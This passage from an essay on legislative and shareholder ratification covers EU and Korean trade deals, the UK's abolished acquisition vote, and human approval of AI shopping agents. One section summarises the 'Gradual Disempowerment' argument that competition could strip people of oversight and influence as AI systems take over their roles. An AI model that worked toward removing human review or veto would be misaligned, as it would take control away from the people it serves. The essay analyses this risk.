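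The EU then began to structure its trade agreements so that national parliaments did not have to approve them. In May 2017 its highest court ruled that the EU could conclude nearly all of a trade agreement with Singapore on its own. The main exception was the system for settling disputes between investors and governments. The European Commission, which negotiates for the member countries, put investment protection into a separate agreement with Singapore and did the same with Vietnam. It left investment protection out of its agreement with Japan altogether. As a result, the trade agreements needed approval only from the member governments and the European Parliament.

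This went further than fast track because it took the vote on trade away from national and regional parliaments. Canada's experience had shown future partners why that might be useful, but the Commission had its own reasons for wanting it, since a negotiator whose deals keep failing at home has nearly as much to gain from fewer ratifiers as the other side does.

The EU and Mercosur, the South American trade bloc led by Brazil and Argentina, finished negotiating an agreement in December 2024. The European Commission drafted a broad partnership agreement, which every national parliament must ratify, and a separate trade agreement that doesn't need their approval. France could not block the deal alone, and in January 2026 a large enough majority of EU governments approved it over the objections of France and four others. The two blocs signed it on 17 January.

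Four days later the European Parliament voted by 334 to 324 to ask the EU's highest court whether the agreement was lawful, including the way the Commission had split it. Opponents had lost their national vetoes and had turned to the one parliament that still had a vote. The Parliament cannot give its final consent until the court answers, which can take more than a year. In February the Commission announced that it would apply the trade part provisionally without waiting for the Parliament's consent.

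The EU had also made concessions to win over its own hesitant member governments, above all Italy's. It promised them stronger safeguards against surges of South American farm imports and earlier access to farm funds. As when American senators asked for new weapons, the side that needed ratification had to make some of the concessions itself.

### South Korea's investment law

Because votes in Congress are hard to win, American presidents have lately acted on trade without them. Trump imposed his 2025 tariffs by declaring an economic emergency, and offered to lower them for countries that made concessions. He could lower them by executive order, but some of his trading partners had to pass new laws to make their concessions.

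South Korea agreed in 2025 to invest $350 billion in the United States in return for a cut in tariffs from 25 to 15 percent. During the talks, Korean politicians used their parliament much as Carter had used the Senate. The prime minister, Kim Min-seok, told the National Assembly in September that its approval might be necessary, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Minseok*. Lawmakers took a similar message to American business leaders, who stood to lose if the investments stalled. One lawmaker told Financial News, a Korean newspaper, that they were explaining that the Assembly "cannot ratify" investments made in cash, not threatening to reject the deal.

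The final terms capped the investments at $20 billion a year. The Assembly may have helped secure that cap, but South Korea had another strong argument, that paying faster would drain its foreign currency reserves.

The United States also seems to have wanted a deal that needed no ratification. South Korea's foreign minister, Cho Hyun, told the Assembly that Washington had preferred a memorandum of understanding to a treaty from the beginning, and had done the same with other countries (*Korea-US joint fact sheet does not require Assembly ratification*, The Korea Times). This is one side's account, but it is the closest example in these trade cases of a counterparty choosing the form of a deal to keep a legislature out.

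The Korean government was happy to agree. The main opposition party argued that the constitution required ratification because of the cost to the public. The ruling party replied that ratification would be a strategic mistake. "If we go through ratification, only Korea ends up being legally bound," said its spokesperson Kim Hyun-jung, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Seoul says US tariff agreement already in force without legislative passage* (2026). Schelling's negotiator wants a parliament that can stop him from conceding more, whereas Kim worried that parliament could not easily withdraw its approval once it had ratified the deal.

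The investments still needed a law to fund and manage them. Under the memorandum, the tariff cut applied from the start of the month in which the bill reached the Assembly. The ruling party submitted the bill on 26 November 2025, and the United States cut its tariffs. But on 26 January 2026 Trump announced that he was raising them back to 25 percent because the Assembly had not approved the deal (Boak and Kim, 2026, *Trump threatens to hike tariffs on South Korea*). The South Korean government replied that the memorandum required only that the bill be submitted, and that lawmakers had always planned to consider it in February.

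Trump's threat left the Assembly free to reject the bill but gave it more to lose by doing so. The parties soon set up a special committee for the bill, and the Assembly passed it on 12 March by 226 votes to 8. According to Associated Press' *South Korean lawmakers pass law to manage Seoul's pledge of $350 billion* (2026), the threat had increased the pressure on the opposition to let the bill through. The delay did not visibly improve the terms.

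Some lawmakers wanted a veto over individual investments. Son Sol, of a small opposition party, complained that the law gave the Assembly too little power to review and reject them. The Korea Economic Institute of America's *The $350 Billion MOU Moves Forward After South Korea Passes Investment Act* (2026) explains that Trump selects the projects and South Korea has to pay within forty days of receiving instructions. Under the law, Korean committees check whether a project is commercially sound, and the Assembly has a say only over unsound projects that the government considers necessary for national security or supply chains.

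Approval by South Korea's legislature brought the country little relief from US trade pressure. Hours before the vote, the Trump administration opened a new investigation that could lead to further tariffs. The US Supreme Court had struck down the emergency tariffs, and the administration was looking for other legal grounds to replace them. In October, South Korea put its first $2.4 billion into a gas-fired power plant in Texas. Meanwhile, Trump was pressing it to join a gas project in Alaska and threatening higher tariffs, according to *Korea begins US investment but trade pressure persists* (Ko, 2026).

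American support for South Korea's nuclear-powered submarines, part of the same package, has also stalled. After the Democrats won the November midterm elections, Ji (2026) warned in *Seoul’s deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington* that a divided Washington could make both sides' promises harder to keep. The president can make a deal quickly without Congress, but he can also threaten to undo it in a social media post. A partner that wants the terms to last may therefore have reason to want the other side's legislature involved.

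The European Parliament was harder to rush. Under a deal from July 2025, most European exports to the United States pay a 15 percent tariff, and the EU promised to abolish its tariffs on American industrial goods, which required a law. In January 2026 Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs unless the United States gained control of Greenland, and the Parliament stopped work on that law. He withdrew the threat within days. The Parliament paused again in February, after the Supreme Court's ruling, and in March it voted for the tariff cuts with conditions, including an expiry date. It could add them because this was an ordinary European law, which it may amend, while fast track is designed to prevent such amendments by Congress.

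### Helping the other side win its vote

A counterparty can also make a deal easier to approve. It gives up least when the ratifier wants something that it does not mind giving. In the 100-point example, suppose the counterparty can add a clause that lowers its own payoff by 5 points and is worth 15 to the ratifier. Her minimum now lies between 25 and 65 rather than 40 and 80. The counterparty's best offer falls from 70 to 60, and the chance of approval rises from 75 to 87.5 percent. The counterparty's average rises from 22.5 points to 30.6, after subtracting the 5 points for the clause. The average for the ratifier's side rises from 52.5 to 65.6, including the clause's value.

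In the 1990 talks on German reunification, for example, the United States and West Germany wanted a united Germany to belong to NATO, the Western military alliance. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had to persuade generals and party officials who regarded this as a defeat to accept it. The US secretary of state, James Baker, compiled nine assurances, including limits on the German army and a delay before NATO troops entered the former East Germany. In July, while Gorbachev faced his critics at a Communist Party congress, NATO's leaders declared that they no longer considered the Soviet Union an enemy and invited him to address the alliance.

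The declaration required little of NATO and gave Gorbachev something to show his critics. West Germany gave more, agreeing to pay 12 billion marks and lend another 3 billion without interest, largely to bring Soviet troops home and house them. The Soviet parliament ratified the treaty in March 1991.

The money is hard to classify. It helped Gorbachev at home, but it was also a better offer, and he got it partly because the West believed he might fall without it. The Soviet Union also had more than 300,000 soldiers in East Germany, which would have given even a leader with no critics a strong bargaining position.

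Help of this kind depends on knowing what the ratifier wants. Baker could follow Gorbachev's problems closely because the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, discussed them with him. Most negotiators are more guarded, because if they admit which small concession would win the vote at home, they lose the chance to hold out for a large one.

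## Pressure to drop the human vote in company takeovers and AI-agent commerce

Until July 2024, a company with a premium listing in London needed its shareholders' approval to buy a business that was large relative to its own size. Its managers negotiated the price, and its shareholders could only accept or refuse the result, which the seller knew from the start. Economists have estimated what the vote was worth to those shareholders. The regulator abolished the requirement partly because companies and their advisers reported that sellers avoided buyers who needed a shareholder vote.

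### Every deal passed

Becht, Polo and Rossi (2016), in *Does Mandatory Shareholder Voting Prevent Bad Acquisitions?*, examined 1,264 acquisitions that UK companies announced between 1992 and 2010. Under the listing rules, the buyer's shareholders had to vote if any of several ratios exceeded 25 percent, including the target's assets or profits relative to the buyer's and the price relative to the buyer's market value. This applied to 383 of the deals, and shareholders approved every one that reached a vote.

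Shareholder votes seem to matter even though shareholders rarely reject a deal. In the three days around the announcement, the buyer's shares beat the market by an average of 2.5 percent if the deal needed a vote and by 0.8 percent if it did not. In total, the buyers' shareholders gained $13.6 billion from the deals that needed a vote and lost $3 billion on the rest, where some of the biggest buyers did badly.

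Companies that buy large targets may differ in other ways from those that buy small ones, so Becht and colleagues also compared deals near the 25 percent line. In deals worth roughly 15 to 35 percent of the buyer's market value, buyers gained 3 percent with a vote and 0.8 percent without one. In a stricter test on 174 deals, they combined the size measures into one score and found that the buyer's gain jumped at the line. Deals did not bunch just below the line, so companies apparently did not shrink them to avoid a vote.

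The 2.2-point difference is a share of the buyer's total value. If the target costs about a quarter of that value, the vote was worth around 9 percent of the purchase price.

### Lower prices, but why?

Becht and colleagues found no drop in the number of deals from just below the line to just above it. There should have been a drop if the vote worked by discouraging bad deals altogether, so they concluded that it held down the price instead. For targets with publicly traded shares, buyers near the line paid 33.3 percent more than the market price when they needed a vote and 52.5 percent more when they did not. That would save about an eighth of the price, which is roughly enough to explain the shareholders' gain. The evidence is thin, though, because the difference is significant only at the 10 percent level and nearly disappears across all sizes of deal.

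A shareholder vote could lower the price by protecting the buyer's shareholders from their own chief executive or by giving the buyer leverage over the seller. A chief executive who tends to overpay may bid less because the shareholders would object to a higher price. Or the seller may accept less because it knows the shareholders won't approve more, which is Schelling's argument. The paper mentions both explanations, but its data can't separate them because the offers and counteroffers behind each price were secret.

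The failed deals suggest that any leverage from needing a vote disappeared when the seller had another buyer. Buyers who needed a vote withdrew from 20 deals, and in 16 of them a rival had offered more. In 14 of those 16, the winner did not need a vote under these rules. Losing may have been good for the losing buyer's shareholders if the winner overpaid, but it did not get them the company for less.

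A demanding ratifier does not always help a negotiator, as the insurer Prudential found in 2010 after it agreed to buy the Asian life-insurance business of the American company AIG for $35.5 billion. Becht and colleagues report that Prudential's shares fell 22 percent relative to the market in two days, and that a leading adviser to shareholders recommended voting no. Prudential then made a lower offer, AIG refused it, and the deal collapsed before any vote. Prudential's share price recovered almost completely, a sign that investors were relieved. But AIG floated the business in Hong Kong that autumn, and ten years later the business was worth more than three times Prudential's first offer.

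Managers themselves may also try to avoid a vote. When the American food company Kraft bid for Cadbury in 2010, it planned to issue so many new shares that New York's listing rules required a shareholder vote. Kraft's largest shareholder, Warren Buffett, objected that the price was too high. Kraft changed the financing so it no longer needed the vote, and bought Cadbury.

### How the UK vote ended

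The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which sets the UK listing rules, replaced the shareholder vote with a duty to publish details of the deal. The change, set out in the FCA's *PS24/6* (2024), took effect on 29 July 2024. Shareholders still vote on reverse takeovers, in which a company buys a business at least as big as itself.

According to the FCA's December 2023 consultation, banks, law firms and listed companies said that sellers in auctions left UK-listed companies off the shortlist because their shareholders might vote no, although shareholders hardly ever did. They said shortlisted UK-listed companies had to bid more than their rivals and accept high break fees, which a buyer pays if it fails to complete the purchase. This is the clearest report of counterparties avoiding a side because it has a ratifier, but it is second-hand, as the FCA did not publish any seller's own account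 of whom it had turned away.

Needing a vote slowed companies down. They had to send the regulator a draft of the shareholder document six to eight weeks before announcing a deal. In the sample Becht and colleagues studied, a third of the votes took place more than a month after the announcement.

The FCA's respondents put the extra cost at up to 2 percent of a deal's value, or £24.1 million on an average deal of £1.2 billion. The risk of a refusal is unlikely to explain a cost that high. If one vote in a hundred failed, each failure would have to cost the seller £2.4 billion, twice the price of the business, to justify an extra £24.1 million per deal. Delay must account for some of the cost, and 2 percent was the top of the range.

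These respondents thought the vote made UK companies pay more, while Becht and colleagues found they paid less. Both could be right, because the lower prices were for companies with publicly traded shares, whereas many auctions are for private companies or single divisions. Any extra a buyer paid would already have reduced its share price, so it can't be subtracted again from the 9 percent.

The FCA dismissed the study, along with others, partly because it thought they relied on comparisons between countries. The version described here compares UK deals with other UK deals, so that objection does not apply to it. The FCA's better objection was that such studies miss deals in which the seller never considered a UK buyer. A company left off the shortlist has no deal to announce, so there is no share-price reaction from which to measure its loss.

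The FCA reported 13 responses in favour of the final proposal, from companies and their advisers, and 13 strongly against, from investors and their advisers. Investors argued that the prospect of a vote disciplined directors. Small shareholders were especially exposed, because a board might consult its largest investors privately but not them. Index funds could not easily sell their shares if they disliked a deal. The £34 billion pension scheme Railpen warned that the change could dilute shareholders' rights, according to Pensions Expert's *Railpen laments opportunity lost as FCA unveils listings overhaul*. In MoneyWeek's *FCA makes sweeping changes to UK listing rules*, Jen Sisson, who runs the investor group ICGN, complained that investors "have not been heard".

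The FCA replied that the UK was an outlier in requiring such a vote, and that the same investors bought shares in countries that did not require one. It said companies could still choose to offer shareholders a vote. But a vote that directors can skip gives shareholders little protection from them. It is also poor leverage against a seller, who can ask the directors to skip it.

Foreign governments accepted a vote in Congress as long as it came without amendments, but the new UK listing rules removed the shareholder vote on large transactions. By the end of August 2025 there had been 33 such transactions under the new rules, only 11 of them acquisitions, according to Simmons & Simmons' *New UK Listing Rules* (2025). That is too few to show whether buyers now pay more, and there seems to be no study of prices since the change.

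Clifford Chance's *The New UK Listing Rules One Year On* (2025) reports that companies still consult some investors in confidence before announcing a deal. Companies had blamed the vote for high break fees, but the fees have risen since the vote ended. The new rules also removed an effective cap on break fees of 1 percent of the company's market value, and some deals now have fees of up to 3 percent. The FCA plans a formal review in five years.

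### When the wait is longer than the negotiation

A month's delay may be tolerable in a takeover that took half a year to arrange. But if two AI agents can settle a price in a minute, waiting an hour for the owner's approval makes the deal take about sixty times as long.

In Project Deal, Anthropic's marketplace for its employees, nobody could veto a deal their agent made. No agent could therefore lose a sale because its owner was slow to answer, and counterparties had no veto to complain about. The experiment shows that people will take part in a market without a veto, at least for small sums, but it does not show that anyone would have pressed them to give up a veto if they had had one.

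*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, that also worked without human approval. Customers' agents looked for restaurants or home repairs, exchanged messages with businesses' agents and paid for the offer they chose. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received. Replying fast gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that offering better quality did.

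In such a market, a business whose manager has to approve every quote would seldom be first. It would lose orders to faster competitors without any customer's agent asking it to remove the manager. A customer who wanted to approve her own purchase would not be at the same disadvantage, because the businesses would already have made their offers. The preference for first offers may be a weakness of the models available in 2025. An agent that waited ten minutes and compared all the offers would give the manager time to read the quote.

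### Buying while the owner is away

Payment systems have to establish whether a person agreed to a purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in September 2025, has separate technical rules for purchases that a shopper confirms and purchases that an agent makes in her absence.

If the shopper is present, her agent fills a basket and she ratifies the purchase with a digital signature, which fixes the items and the price. If she will be away, she signs instructions beforehand, for example to buy two concert tickets for at most $200 as soon as they go on sale. The agent can then buy anything that fits the instructions. A merchant that can read the $200 limit has little reason to charge less. Similarly, agents in Liu's tests did badly after revealing their owner's limit.

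AP2 does not push merchants towards the second arrangement. A merchant that is unsure what the absent shopper wants can require her to come back and confirm. The payment record also shows the bank whether she was present, so a bank could treat purchases made in her absence as riskier. When OpenAI let people buy from shops inside ChatGPT that same month, it was more cautious and had them confirm each order.

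### Do merchants want agents with full authority?

No merchant, platform or supplier is publicly known to have turned away an AI agent because a person still had to approve its deals. At least one large platform, eBay, instead bans AI agents that place orders "without human review" unless it has given permission. The ban is in a user agreement that took effect in February 2026.

eBay may have reasons for this other than helping its customers bargain harder. Online marketplaces earn money from advertisements and recommendations, which a person sees and an agent may ignore. They may also want to control which companies' agents can use their sites. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over a browser agent that shopped on Amazon for its users and, according to Amazon, did not identify itself.

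Some suppliers have already negotiated with software that could close a deal. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek et al., 2022) describes a trial in which a chatbot negotiated with 89 suppliers for Walmart and reached agreement with 64 percent of them. Walmart wanted the chatbot because its staff had no time to negotiate with so many small suppliers. The suppliers had not asked for it, and they liked being able to take their time over an offer, so speed mattered less to them than one might expect.

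### How competition could remove a veto

A veto could still disappear without any counterparty objecting to it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments have served people's interests partly because they needed people to work, buy things, vote and fight. As AI takes over more of these roles, they will have less reason to serve those interests. Organisations that keep people involved when it is slower or more expensive will lose ground to those that do not, and people could lose their influence without anyone intending it.

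The end of the UK shareholder vote partly fits this argument. The FCA removed the vote over shareholders' objections because it worried that companies would list in countries with lighter rules. But AI played no part, and the FCA made the decision openly after two rounds of consultation.

For a company that buys through AI agents, the pressure to drop human approval depends on whether reviewing purchases costs more than it saves. Suppose a manager's review costs $2 in time and delay, and one purchase in 200 is a mistake she would catch. If the average mistake costs $100, reviewing saves 50 cents per purchase, so a competitor that stops reviewing is $1.50 better off each time. If the average mistake costs $10,000, reviewing saves $50, and a competitor that stops is $48 worse off per purchase on average. Competition is therefore likely to remove human approval from small, routine purchases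 first.

The pressure to drop human review could reach large purchases later. If agents improve until they make only one such mistake in 10,000 purchases, reviewing a purchase on which a mistake would cost $10,000 saves $1 on average and still costs $2. Dropping the review then makes sense for each company individually, so Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on anyone being careless.

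The calculation leaves out any better offers that a veto might bring. A company deciding whether to keep its reviews would probably leave them out too, because it can count the hours its managers spend on reviews but can't see what suppliers would have offered without them.

### Why the other side may want a signature

The law is increasingly removing one reason a merchant might insist on human approval, which is doubt that a contract made by an AI agent is binding. In 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a model law on automated contracting, which countries can copy into their own law. Under it, a contract can be valid even if software made it without a person's review. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, what the software does counts as the act of whoever uses it for that purpose.

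The model law also bars a party from relying on something the other party's system did if it knew, or should have known, that the other party could not reasonably have expected it. Suppose an agent agrees to pay $3,000 for a bicycle worth $300. The seller should probably suspect a mistake, so it could lose the sale in court. If the buyer herself had approved the price, the seller could argue that she knew what her agent was doing.

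Courts may also enforce a surprising deal, but this can take years. In April 2017 a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led to automated trades at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled them, and B2C2, the trading firm that had profited, sued. In 2020, nearly three years after the trades, Singapore's Court of Appeal decided that the exchange had no right to cancel. Since no person had agreed to the individual trades, the court looked at what the programmer of B2C2's software had known.

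European consumer law gives online sellers a more direct reason to want a person involved in the purchase. A seller must make sure that a consumer expressly acknowledges her obligation to pay when she places an order, usually with a clearly labelled button. If the seller doesn't, the order does not bind her. It is less clear what happens when her AI agent presses the button.

Merchants also worry about disputed payments. A shopper who tells her bank that she never agreed to a purchase may get her money back at the merchant's expense. A basket she signed herself is strong evidence against her. If she only signed an instruction to buy "white running shoes", she can still argue that the shoes her agent bought were not the ones she meant.

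Human approval matters less to a counterparty that can hold the company using the agent liable anyway. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, a California law has barred companies that develop or use an AI system from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously. The ruling and the law make it harder for a company to disown its agent's mistakes.

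All these reasons give a merchant an interest in proving that a person agreed, but not in having that person take time to consider refusing. The merchant's ideal customer immediately approves everything with a signature that will hold up in a dispute. Merchants who insist on human approval may therefore encourage people to approve purchases without considering them.

The law can preserve a buyer's real power to refuse even where merchants would prefer that buyers didn't have it. Consumers in the European Union can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, and the seller's terms can't take that right away. A shopper whose AI agent bought the wrong running shoes can send them back. But every other shopper has the same right, so it is unlikely to get her a better price than they get.
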